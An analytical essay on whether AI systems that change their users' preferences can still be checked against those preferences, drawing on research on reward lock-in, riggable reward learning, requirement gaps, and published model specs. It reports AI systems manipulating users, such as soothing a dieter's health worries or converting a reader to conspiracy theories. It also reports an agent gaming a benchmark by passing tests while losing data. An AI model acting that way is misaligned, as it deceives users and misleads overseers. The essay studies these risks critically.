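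None of these studies observed a deployed system that became better at making lasting changes to its users because the changed users gave it higher scores. Without evidence of this link between the incentive to influence users and lasting changes in their preferences, we can't tell whether a deployed assistant changes what people want only as a side effect.

The boiler company's supplier could look for this link by training one assistant on clerks' immediate choices and another on their approval over the following three months. It could then randomly assign each office to one of the two assistants or to none, with the last group as an inaction baseline. If the assistant trained on long-term approval changed clerks' choices between sample emails more than the other did, and the difference remained after the supplier removed both, the supplier would have evidence that this training had made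 the assistant better at changing people.

The supplier would still have to find out whether the change in the clerks had caused the higher approval. It could show both assistants' drafts to clerks who had never used either. If the assistant trained on long-term approval was ahead among its own clerks but not among these new ones, its lead would probably have come from changing the clerks who used it, not from writing better drafts.

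## Which of a person's successive preferences should count

Even if the boiler company's supplier ran that trial and found that its assistant had changed the clerks' tastes, it would still have to decide whether to serve the new tastes or the old ones. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the choice with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must either overrule what she wants now or drop an instruction she gave for exactly this situation.

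In a second version of the story, a developer has trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her. She keeps eating badly and ends up content. The Alice who first asked for help would find this outcome horrifying.

Developers often make this choice without discussing it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that developers either adopt a fixed set of values or preferences as the target, or personalise an assistant to whatever its user currently seems to want. In Alice's case, a fixed target favours the preference she had when she gave the instruction, while personalisation favours what she wants when she is hungry.

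### Whether the preference has changed at all

A developer has to know that an earlier and a later preference differ before choosing between them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied how stable people's moral judgements are in *Moral Change or Noise?*. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, for up to five sessions.

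The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to the repeated comparisons about 6–20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. Inattention probably caused some of these changes. But when the researchers fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, each person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which a constant level of inattention would not cause.

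Some participants considered fewer factors over time. Someone who stops considering how much a patient used to drink may have decided that it is irrelevant, or she may be tired of reading eight facts about every patient. Only the first would be a good reason to update an AI system trained on her answers, and we can't tell from her choices alone which reason she had. Keswani and colleagues therefore conclude that whether to follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither depends on why the person's answers changed.

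### Eight objectives and four test cases

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives a developer could give a system. Under each one, a different version of the person scores what the system does. They assumed the developer already knows how every version would score every action, so the problems they found don't come from poor measurement.

The table shows what the best policy under each objective would do in four of their examples. Conspiracy theories turn Bob into a believer who wants more of them. A trusting reader gives a misleading headline a high score, but it leaves her disillusioned. Diana hates her AI trainer's nudges until she has exercised. Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him to, but he would then dislike life as a poet.

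| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Convert Bob? | Make Derek a poet? | Show clickbait? | Nudge Diana? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that moment | Yes | No | On the last step | Yes |
| Myopic | The person's at that moment, ignoring all later steps | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Initial | Those the person started with | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
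| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | No | No | No | No |
| Privileged | One set that the developer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to have, each with a veto | No | No | No | No |

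The reason for using present preferences is that the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. Bob is a counterexample, because the real-time objective rewards the system for changing his preferences so that he gives higher scores. The myopic objective removes that reward by ignoring the future, but a system following it shows the reader clickbait.

Natural shifts and constrained real-time reward both use the inaction baseline, which is how a person's preferences would have developed without the system. Natural shifts allows people to mature on their own, but it can serve preferences a person no longer has. If the site had shown only ordinary news, the reader would have stayed trusting, and trusting readers like clickbait. The system therefore keeps showing her clickbait even after she has become disillusioned. Constrained real-time reward avoids this by forbidding the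 system to alter her preferences at all. But the same rule stops Diana's trainer from making her want to exercise, although changing her habits may be the whole point of having a trainer.

A developer could instead try to work out what someone would want under ideal conditions. The philosopher Richard Brandt described an ideal judge as "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar goal for AI, based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. An advantage is that a manipulated person's approval doesn't count. However, nobody can put Alice into such a state and ask her, so someone else has to decide what the ideal Alice would say. The assistant will refuse to order the fast food if the developer thinks she would put health first, and will order it if he thinks she would put freedom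 first.

### Reward lock-in and the would-be poet

Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences can reward a system for preventing changes in them that she would otherwise have made. This can happen even though the objective seems safe, since later changes in her preferences never affect the score and the system seems to have no reason to cause any. Carroll and colleagues call the problem *reward lock-in*. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he later loses interest on his own, it converts him back. Asking him again may not help, because a locked-in Bob will say he wants things to stay as they are.

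Another of their examples uses Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare soups together. A human player starts out caring only about the score and delivering plates, but she would come to enjoy handling onions if she tried it. A robot partner that follows her initial preferences has a reason to block her from putting an onion in a pot, even when adding the onion would raise the team's score. If she came to like handling onions, she would deliver fewer plates, which would count against the robot's objective.

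Derek's case shows that an initial-preference system can also change someone. Derek rates a poet's life highly before he has lived it, so the system motivates him to become a poet. Once he is one, he rates every further step at −10, but the system doesn't count those ratings and keeps encouraging him. It has given him what he originally wanted, and this has made him miserable and turned him against poetry.

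Carroll and colleagues adapted Derek from an example in *Reasons and Persons*, a 1984 book by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Parfit's version, a young man wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later lost the desire. Now he is older and no longer wants to be one. Parfit asks whether the old desire still gives him a reason to write poems. People think it sensible to provide for desires they don't have yet but will have in old age. If a desire can matter before someone has it, it is hard to explain why it should stop mattering once they have lost it.

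The best reply is that many desires depend on a judgement. The young man wanted to be a poet because he thought it the best way to spend a life. If he has since decided that he was wrong, his old desire should count no more than any other mistake he has corrected. But this reply doesn't justify ignoring Alice's first instruction, because being hungry hasn't changed her mind about her health.

Parfit (1973) had already discussed a case closer to Alice's in *Later selves and moral principles*. A young Russian will inherit a large estate and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to, and in middle age he does ask. Parfit argues that personal identity may be a matter of degree, in which case the wife could regard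 the young man as a different self. The older man could not then release her from the promise, because she made it to someone else.

This argument supports an assistant that refuses Alice's order, but its premise can also support obeying it. If the older man is someone else, the younger one had less right to give away his property. The argument is also stronger for changes that take half a lifetime than for Alice's, which may have taken an afternoon.

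### Adaptive preferences

Judging outcomes by a person's final preferences has the advantage of hindsight. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to common ways of training chatbots, in which people rate an answer after reading all of it. Its weakness is that it ignores the preferences the person held earlier. Under the real-time objective, converting Bob is worthwhile only over three or more steps. Under the final objective, it is worthwhile after a single step, because the converted Bob's preferences are used to score that first step too.

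The philosopher Jon Elster gave a more general reason to distrust later preferences in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. The title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. People likewise stop wanting things they can't have, often without noticing, and Elster called preferences formed this way *adaptive preferences*. He argued that satisfying them is a poor measure of how well a society serves people, because people's circumstances shaped those preferences. A very poor person who has stopped hoping for more may be satisfied with little.

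An AI system could produce adaptive preferences just by being limited. If the boiler company's assistant can't attach diagrams, the clerks may stop thinking of including them in emails. If surveyed, they would then say they are happy with plain text. The supplier could test this by adding diagrams for a month and asking the clerks again.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner replied in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that adapting can be reasonable. A singer who loses her voice and comes to love teaching has adapted to a lack of options, but it would be odd to say that her love of teaching doesn't count. If she would still endorse it after reflecting on where it came from, we have little reason to disregard it. This reply is less convincing when the system that changed someone's preferences also influences how she reflects on them. Alice might endorse her new diet after careful thought,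 but she would be relying on what her assistant told her.

### Choices that change the person choosing

Alice could also think about all this before she buys an assistant. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that this kind of planning can't work in the usual way for some decisions. To choose rationally, a person compares how good each outcome would be for her. But some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people things they couldn't have learned otherwise and also change what they value. Before the choice, she doesn't know what the new life would be like, and she has no neutral standard for comparing the two lives, because her present values favour one and her future values may favour the other.

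One answer is that people can learn from others who have made the same choice, and can treat their own future values as another uncertainty. This helps with the missing information but leaves open which values should guide the choice. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should decide using her current beliefs about what is likely to happen and a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value.

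Suppose the Alice who gave the instruction scores refusing the fast food at 10 and ordering it at 0, while the hungry Alice scores refusing at 2 and ordering at 8. With equal weights, refusing wins by 6 to 4. If the hungry Alice's scores get 70% of the weight, ordering wins by 5.6 to 4.4. Ordering wins whenever her scores get more than 62.5% of the weight, and the developer can't determine the right weight by measurement. Adding the scores is also valid only if an 8 from one Alice means the same as an 8 from the other. Carroll and colleagues add that if people reconsider the weights at every decision, they may make plans they don't keep.

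If every future self gets some weight, an AI system that can influence its users can raise the weighted average by producing a future self who gives very high scores. The developer could give no weight to selves produced by manipulation, but would then need a way to recognise manipulation without relying on anyone's scores.

### Unambiguous desirability

The last row of the table avoids weights by requiring agreement. Carroll and colleagues call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person that the system could bring about considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing:

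EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

EU_θ(π) is the total score that the person in mental state θ would expect to give the policy π, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. If several policies pass, the system should choose one for which any other passing policy that is better for one version of the person is worse for another.

The rule does allow some influence. Taylor, another of their examples, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. After taking up either career, Taylor would prefer it to the other, but would still agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career.

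Usually at least one version of the person objects. The original Bob vetoes conspiracy theories, and the tired Diana vetoes nudges. An energetic Diana would rate doing nothing at −100, but the rule always permits it because it compares doing nothing only with itself. The more a system can change people, the more versions of them have a veto, including versions that only brainwashing could produce. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) objects that the rule is so conservative that it makes alignment trivial. Taylor's case shows that this objection is overstated, but it fairly describes what happens whenever a person's possible selves disagree.

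Philosophers reached a similar rule in discussing *nudges*, small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. One test of a nudge is whether people judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew credits L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein with the objection that this test fails when a nudge changes someone's values, since she may approve of the nudge only because it changed them. According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew's stricter test requires people to approve both before and after. That would rule out the assistant that soothes Alice's worries about her health, because she would have rejected it at the start. It would also rule out a teacher whose pupil is grateful only afterwards.

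### Judging how the change came about

All of these rules judge a change by what some version of the person thinks of the result. Pettigrew (2021) observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have discussed at length what changing values mean for rational choice, but have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann asks a closely related question, which is whether a change came about in an acceptable way, whatever the person ended up valuing. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes how an institution came to power or makes decisions rather than whether its decisions are good.

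In her example, three people come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens attentively for weeks until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley had no view on jazz until a recommender system began suggesting videos about it. All three have the same new taste, so the taste can't explain why Elsa's case seems wrong and Daniel's doesn't.

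Ammann explains that Daniel directed the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any time. The cult took that ability away from Elsa. Finley's case falls in between. Nobody forced him to watch the videos, but he didn't set out to change, and the platform may have made it harder for him to stop. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann's 2023 workshop paper, concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. Reward lock-in fails the second requirement.

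We can turn this idea into three tests. A process is open if the person knows that someone is trying to change her and how. It is reversible if she can stop and go back. She can contest it if her objections affect what happens next.

Reversibility can't be a strict requirement, because a good literature teacher's influence is acceptable without it. She does well on the first test because she tells her class that she hopes they will come to enjoy a difficult novel. She does badly on the second because children can't leave school, and a pupil who has learned to notice irony can't unlearn it. Her influence is acceptable mainly because pupils can argue with her and her lessons make them better at arguing.

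A therapist's client has usually asked to change and can stop coming. The main risk is that the client may be too distressed to object, so a good therapist explains the method and checks that the client still agrees with its aims. Refusing to influence the client would be no safer. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot follows the preferences he had at the start. If he began by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot would encourage them, even if he would otherwise have questioned them later.

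An addictive game can formally pass all three tests. The player knows that it is a game, can close it at any moment and can complain to the company. But daily rewards that disappear if she misses a day make it harder for her to stop, which is the ability the second test depends on. That test should therefore measure whether players can cut back when they want to. A company could ask players whether they want to play less, then check a month later how many of those who said yes were playing less. Developers of companion chatbots could do the same.

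Alice's case is harder for Ammann's account, because Alice deliberately gave up some of her freedom to change course. If legitimate change requires that freedom, her assistant should accept the new order, and nobody could use an assistant to resist temptation. Ammann accepts that her standard will sometimes rule out changes that would have been good from several points of view, but she thinks the risks of dropping it are worse. The tests also depend on people being willing to object, and Bob won't contest the conspiracy theories once he believes them, even though he is free to.

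### Learning that a system cannot influence

A developer might try to remove the problem by building a system that can't affect what it learns about people's wants. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, defined this property mathematically. They studied an *agent*, a system that chooses actions, while it is still learning which reward function it should maximise. Its learning process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world alone determine the right reward function, and the agent's actions can only help it discover those facts:

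P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over every possible world μ

Here R is a reward function and h is the history of everything the agent has done and observed. The first factor in the sum is the chance that R is right in a given world. The second is the chance that the agent is in that world, given its history.

In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which career a parent recommends. Banking is worth 10 points and medicine is worth 1. If the parents are certain to agree, the process of learning her goal is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose her own goal by choosing whom to ask. In the paper's terms, such a process is *riggable*. The child would ask her mother even if doing so lost her a point under both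 goals, since 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1.

An agent can sometimes earn more reward by not learning which goal it should pursue. In one simulation, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor" if asked. But until it asked, its reward was an even mixture of the banker and doctor goals, so it could earn half of the banker's points by taking the money straight away. It therefore never asked, and it scored −0.1 by the doctor's standard when it could have scored 0.9.

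Armstrong and colleagues also defined a weaker property. A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change, on average, which reward function it will end up with. This doesn't prevent all manipulation. For example, a coin toss might decide whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded when the other side wins instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is still 50%, but it will now always be rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

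A developer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the agent's goal with a counterfactual. If she tells an agent to maximise whatever goal is in an envelope in an hour, the agent can write the goal itself. She can instead tell it to maximise the goal that would have been in the envelope if the agent had never been switched on, so that writing a new goal doesn't change what it has to maximise.

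The same method would give the boiler company an assistant that writes the emails its manager would have wanted in December if the company had never bought the assistant. The assistant would gain nothing by changing her taste. But if she would still have wanted blunt emails without the assistant, it would keep writing them even if she now had a good reason to prefer warm ones. For example, customers who would never have phoned to complain might have written to say that the firm's bluntness upset them. The method would exclude what she learned from those emails because she learned it as a result of using the assistant.

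Requiring uninfluenceable learning also conflicts with letting people contest a change. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if humans can modify a learning process while the system is running, it will "almost certainly be riggable", because the system can influence the humans. To prevent this, the developer would have to decide a great deal in advance, and the more firmly she protects the system's goal from manipulation, the less anyone can correct it after a real change of mind. Uninfluenceable learning also doesn't protect people from being changed, since an assistant whose permanent goal is Derek's first ambition is uninfluenceable but would still make him a poet.

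### Setting limits on influence

Since no single version of a person seems to deserve complete authority, Kanwal and Tran propose that developers let a system pursue its best estimate of someone's wellbeing within five limits. The system should not increase conflict between her immediate wants and her deeper commitments. At the end of the period, she should endorse how it went. The system should limit how much and how fast it changes her preferences, and it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

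The second limit has the same weakness as the final objective, because a person whom the system has won over will endorse what it did. The limits on influence and false beliefs are meant to address this, but neither works for every case. To limit influence, Kanwal and Tran add up the distance between a person's preferences and a baseline at every step. If an assistant moves the manager's taste for warmth one point above the baseline in January and leaves it there, the total grows by one point every month. It reaches a limit of five points by the end of May, even if she is glad of the change. Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. For education, they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor.

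The limit on false beliefs would stop the assistant from telling Alice that her diet is harmless, but it would not settle whether to place the order. To settle that, the assistant could ask her at the start how she wants to be able to cancel the instruction. She might choose a one-day delay. If she still wants to cancel the next day, hunger is a less likely explanation. She also isn't bound forever by a decision she made when she was ill. But a delay only helps with passing moods. If the assistant has spent months persuading her not to worry, she will still want to cancel the next day.

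## Whether changing needs can serve as a standard for checking an AI system

After months of reassurance from her assistant, Alice may sincerely report that it serves her well. A developer might take her report as a sign that the assistant has learned the right goals, where its goals are the outcomes it tends to bring about as a result of training. To check those goals, the developer must compare them with a *reference standard*. If that standard is whatever Alice wants today, the assistant has already influenced it.

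We can set out the difficulty as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can check whether a system's learned goals are right without a reference standard.
2. The standard comes from what people need or want.
3. Deploying the system changes what people need or want.
4. The system's own behaviour helps to determine the direction of that change.
5. Therefore, agreement between a system and its present users is weak evidence that its learned goals were right.

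### How well the premises hold up

Checking an AI system almost certainly requires a standard. Even if researchers could read an assistant's goals from its internal workings, they would still need a way to decide whether it should pursue them.

The claim that the standard comes from people's needs and wants is only partly true. The boiler company cares about part numbers because its customers need working boilers, but the manufacturer's catalogue determines whether a number is right. The company can count wrong numbers in January and again in December, and changes in taste won't affect the count. The argument is therefore weak for accuracy, but much stronger for questions such as how warm an email should be or how far to reassure a worried user, because there we have little to judge by except people's opinions.

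Deployment changes needs, and sometimes wants, but the changes may be small, and a standard that shifts only slightly can still be used to detect a serious failure. Zeta's support department needed access controls only because of its new database. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study became only modestly more interested in AI companionship after a month with a friendly chatbot.

Kirk and colleagues' trial also supports the premise about direction, because the effect depended on how friendly the chatbot was. But the argument needs a stronger premise, that a system's influence makes its users more likely to approve of a system with the wrong goals. Otherwise the influence doesn't make their approval weaker evidence, and sometimes it makes it stronger. For example, a reader disillusioned by clickbait is harder to please than before, so her approval counts for more.

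User approval is weaker evidence that an assistant's goals are right if the assistant has influenced its users. Suppose a developer thinks her assistant's goals are equally likely to be right or wrong. If they are right, there is a 90% chance that users will approve. If they are wrong, and the assistant hasn't influenced its users, there is a 30% chance. Approval then raises the probability that the goals are right from 50% to 75%, because 90 / (90 + 30) = 0.75. Now suppose the assistant influences users so that there is an 80% chance they will approve even if its goals are wrong. Approval then raises the probability only to 53%. Disapproval is still informative, since it would lower the probability from 50% to 33%.

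A change in the work can also stop users' approval from distinguishing between two goals. Suppose one version of the boiler company's assistant has learned to write correct drafts and another has learned to write drafts that clerks will send. As long as the clerks look up every part number, both versions have to get the numbers right. Once the clerks trust the drafts and stop looking, the second version can put in any plausible number and the clerks will send the draft as readily as before, even though they still want the right number.

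The conclusion doesn't show that a system's goals are wrong, because a system with excellent goals would change its users too. For example, people who get well-sourced answers for a year may come to insist on sources, and they will then agree with the assistant they learned this from. The conclusion also doesn't make people's earlier wants the right standard. If the boiler company's manager has learned since January that customers disliked her blunt emails, her judgement in December is better than it was in January.

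### The requirement gap and the model gap

If needs keep changing, a developer could keep updating the standard. Krentsel and colleagues, writing in September 2026 about software that AI agents produce, describe how to do this. An agent starts with a set of requirements, R, and a model of the conditions in which the program will run, M. (This is a set of assumptions and tests, not a language model.) The agent then revises the program, P, until an evaluator, E, accepts it:

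E(P, R, M) = pass

R only approximates what the people responsible for the program want, which Krentsel and colleagues call their intent, I. The difference between R and I is the *requirement gap*. Likewise, M only approximates the real world, W, and the difference between them is the *model gap*. Even a mathematical proof that P meets R under the conditions in M closes neither gap.

In one of their examples, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves a piece of data under a name and returns it on request. The agent made it about six times faster, and it passed every correctness test. But the test data followed a predictable pattern, so the new program saved only the pattern's starting point and recalculated the data when asked. It would have lost any real customer's data. There was a requirement gap, because nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever a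 customer gives it, and a model gap, because the predictable test data differed from real data.

To certify that the requirement gap is closed, someone would have to show that R permits exactly the behaviour the responsible people would accept. There are too many possible behaviours for those people to judge each one, and they often can't state the rules behind their judgements. They also discover what they want as they go. A company may not realise that a person should approve large refunds until an agent has paid its first four-figure one.

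The alternative is to train a substitute that predicts people's judgements. Krentsel and colleagues object that such a substitute could match every judgement on record and still differ from people on new cases. The objection also applies to preference models, which are substitutes of this kind.

It is just as hard to certify that the model gap is closed, because reasoning within M cannot reveal what M leaves out. A more detailed model has the same problem. Testing in the real world helps, but some conditions are too rare or dangerous to test, and the world keeps changing. Deploying the program may also change how users behave, which is one of the reasons behind Lehman's uncertainty principle.

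Both gaps can close when the task is narrow enough. An 8-bit adder is a circuit that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 255 and starts again from zero when the total reaches 256, so 200 + 100 gives 44. It has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so an engineer can check them all. But this covers only the arithmetic, and if the buyer also cares about heat or power consumption, the engineer needs more requirements and a more detailed model.

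Certification is a demanding standard, and a gap that nobody can certify as closed may still be small. Krentsel and colleagues therefore aim to keep narrowing the gaps. They propose an outer loop that begins when evidence reduces confidence in the program:

1. Preserve the evidence needed to reproduce what happened.
2. Work out whether the program, the requirements, the model, the evaluator or a safeguard has to change.
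3. Revise whatever was at fault.
4. Let the agent build and test the program again.
5. Release it gradually, with limits on how many people it can affect, conditions for stopping and a tested way to recover.

For the key-value store, the team would add the missing requirement, make the test data unpredictable and release the new version to a small group first. They might also add a monitor that compares what the program returns with what customers saved. AI agents can do much of this work, but Krentsel and colleagues want accountable people to make the important decisions, because only they have the authority to decide what the program should do.

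### When the system has changed the people who revise the requirements

The outer loop relies on people to notice that something is wrong. Krentsel and colleagues define misbehaviour after deployment as behaviour that the responsible people reject because it violates their intent. If those people have come to accept a behaviour, it is not misbehaviour under this definition, and their judgement gives the team no reason to start the loop.

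Even when the loop starts, it can move the requirements towards whatever the system already does. In December the boiler company's manager notices that the requirements still ask for blunt emails, and has the supplier change the word to "warm". Everyone has followed the procedure and the requirement gap is now smaller, but they reduced it by changing the requirement to fit an assistant that had already departed from it.

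Krentsel and colleagues recognise that people refine their intent as they use a program, but they mostly treat this as learning. To limit undue influence, they suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the agent's recommendation. They also warn that automation can deprive people of the practice they need to judge difficult cases. Asking the manager first keeps the current recommendation from influencing her decision, but the thousands of drafts she has already read can still influence her judgement.

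They also argue that extra AI reviewers add little if all the reviewers work from the same requirements and tests, because every reviewer can miss the same omission. The same reasoning applies to people. Ten clerks who have used the same assistant for a year may agree because it has influenced them all in the same way.

The difficulty is less serious when some of the people who revise the requirements don't use the system. Krentsel and colleagues include domain experts and safety reviewers among those who can judge a program on users' behalf. Monitors also help, because a count of wrong part numbers doesn't depend on the manager's taste. But someone first has to realise that those errors are worth counting.

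### Written norms instead of preferences

Another reply is to stop using preferences as the standard. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values, that rational people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that AI systems should therefore follow what one or more people prefer. It points out that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. It proposes that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on these norms.

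We already judge many professionals this way. A pharmacist who sells a regular customer too many sleeping pills has done wrong even if the customer thanks her, and the rule stays the same if the customer comes to want the pills more. A norm for Alice's assistant could likewise forbid it to play down a health risk, however much she came to enjoy the reassurance. People who have never used the assistant can also help negotiate the norm.

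This reply works well against the premise that the standard must come from users' current wants, but some norms still depend on preferences. For example, a sensible norm for the boiler company's assistant is to write in the style the firm asks for, and to apply it someone has to ask the manager what that style is.

The negotiators may also have changed. If most of them have used AI assistants for years, their idea of how an assistant should behave may come from the assistants they know. Pharmacists can draw on long experience of what goes wrong when people sell medicines, but nobody had experience of general-purpose AI assistants before companies released them. People have therefore had to work out many of the norms for assistants while already using them.

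### How OpenAI and Anthropic have revised their written standards

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document describing how their models should behave. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024. Anthropic published the first constitution for Claude in May 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). Neither document is quite what *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes, because the companies consult outsiders but make the final decisions themselves. Still, their revisions show what happens to written norms once people use the systems.

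The table lists some of the main revisions. Most of the entries for the Model Spec come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

| Date | Document | Main changes | What prompted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Model Spec | More emphasis on customisation and freedom to explore ideas | Outside feedback, research and experience of serving users |
| September 2025 | Model Spec | Agents must stay within an agreed scope and limit side effects | Models had begun to take actions as well as chat |
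| October 2025 | Model Spec | Guidance on delusions and mania, and a section on respecting users' real-world ties | Concern about distress and emotional reliance among users |
| December 2025 | Model Spec | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Teenagers' need for clearer boundaries and more support |
| January 2026 | Claude's constitution | Explanations of Anthropic's reasons replace a list of separate principles | Claude's difficulty in applying its guidelines to new situations |
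| August 2026 | Model Spec | Guidance on teenagers' relationships with the assistant and on false premises; removal of outdated advice | Partly, newer models that no longer needed the advice |

Not all of these revisions show that users' needs had changed. Anthropic rewrote the constitution mainly because of how models learn. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that a model needs to understand the reasons for a rule to use good judgement in situations the rule doesn't cover. The September 2025 revision of the Model Spec followed a change in what OpenAI's products could do.

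The October 2025 revision is the best example of a standard that changed because of how people were using a system. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A rule against encouraging emotional reliance on a chatbot is a consequential requirement, because nobody would need it if chatbots didn't exist. This is true even though people needed friends and family long before ChatGPT, and OpenAI described the revision as making longstanding goals more explicit.

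This revision also supports the case for norms. Many users had wanted GPT-4o back partly because they were attached to it. OpenAI moved its written standard towards less attachment, whereas updating it only to match what such users liked would probably have moved it towards more.

But a company can also revise a written standard to match its system. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that when training accidentally teaches a model to depart from the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the model's behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec may be right if the unexpected behaviour is better, but the people who decide may judge it better because they have got used to it. The Spec usually describes behaviour that OpenAI expects to reach within three months, so it stays fairly close to what the models already do.

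Revisions also make it harder to compare models over time. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well models follow the Spec. OpenAI's newer models scored higher, and the company believes that most of the rise reflects real improvement, but a small part comes from judging older models by newer rules. Suppose a model follows 90 of the 100 rules in force at its release. The developer later adds 20 rules, and the model follows 8 of them. Its score falls from 90% to about 82%, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Reporting scores against both the old and new rules would separate the two effects.

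*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". This standard depends on the person's own judgement. It is better than momentary approval, but Claude may have influenced how the person reflects. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues also expect that parts of their current thinking may look "deeply wrong in retrospect", and they plan to keep revising the document.

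Several Claude models commented on drafts of the constitution and often supplied first-draft text. Models may notice ambiguities that people miss, but their comments are not an independent check, because Anthropic had already trained them towards its own idea of good behaviour. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposes that Anthropic always consult Amanda Askell, the constitution's lead author, and the latest Claude Opus model before changing the document, and disclose when it overrides either of them. That would make Anthropic's decisions easier to follow, but it wouldn't make the check independent.

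The main advantage of a written standard is that people can see when it changes. A supplier that retrains a preference model on the latest clicks can shift its standard without anyone deciding to. Someone has to edit a published document to change it, and outsiders can compare the versions and ask for reasons. This works only if the company publishes the standard it uses. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values in late 2025. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training, but did not publish the constitution until January 2026.

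### What practical safeguards would detect

A developer can also look for evidence that the system has influenced less. Four safeguards do this in different ways.

| Safeguard | What it can detect | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated records of needs from before deployment | A departure from what people first wanted | Staff time before the system has been of any use | Needs that arise only through use |
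| Groups that go without the system | How much of a change the system caused | Some people miss its benefits | Influence that reaches these groups indirectly |
| Repeated judgements after a delay or a break | Passing moods, regret and approval that fades without regular use | Slower feedback and disrupted work | Lasting changes |
| Reviewers who don't use the system | Faults that users no longer notice or mind | Experts' time | Facts about the work that only users know |

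Dated records are more useful if they include reasons. In January the boiler company's manager could write that she wants short emails because she thinks customers dislike long ones. If customers' replies later show that they don't, she has a good reason to change the requirement. If she comes to want long emails even though customers still dislike them, something else has changed her mind.

The company should also keep a sample of its old emails, because nobody can predict which qualities will matter later. Krentsel and colleagues note a similar advantage in improving an existing program instead of writing a new one. The old program preserves decisions that nobody wrote down, along with old mistakes. But if the company treated its January records as final, it would reject the marks that show which facts come from the customer's file, and the clerks now need those marks.

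The company could estimate how much of a change the assistant caused by leaving some offices without it and asking clerks everywhere to judge the same 100 drafts in January and December. Suppose clerks in both groups of offices approve 60 drafts in January. In December, clerks with the assistant approve 85 and clerks without it approve 70. The assistant probably accounts for 15 of the 25 additional approvals in the offices that have it, and something else for the other 10.

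That estimate will be too low if the assistant's style also reaches the other offices, for instance through forwarded emails. Such comparisons also become harder as AI spreads. METR found this when some developers refused to work without AI. And if the two groups disagree about a draft, the clerks without the assistant aren't necessarily right, because they may lack experience that the others have gained.

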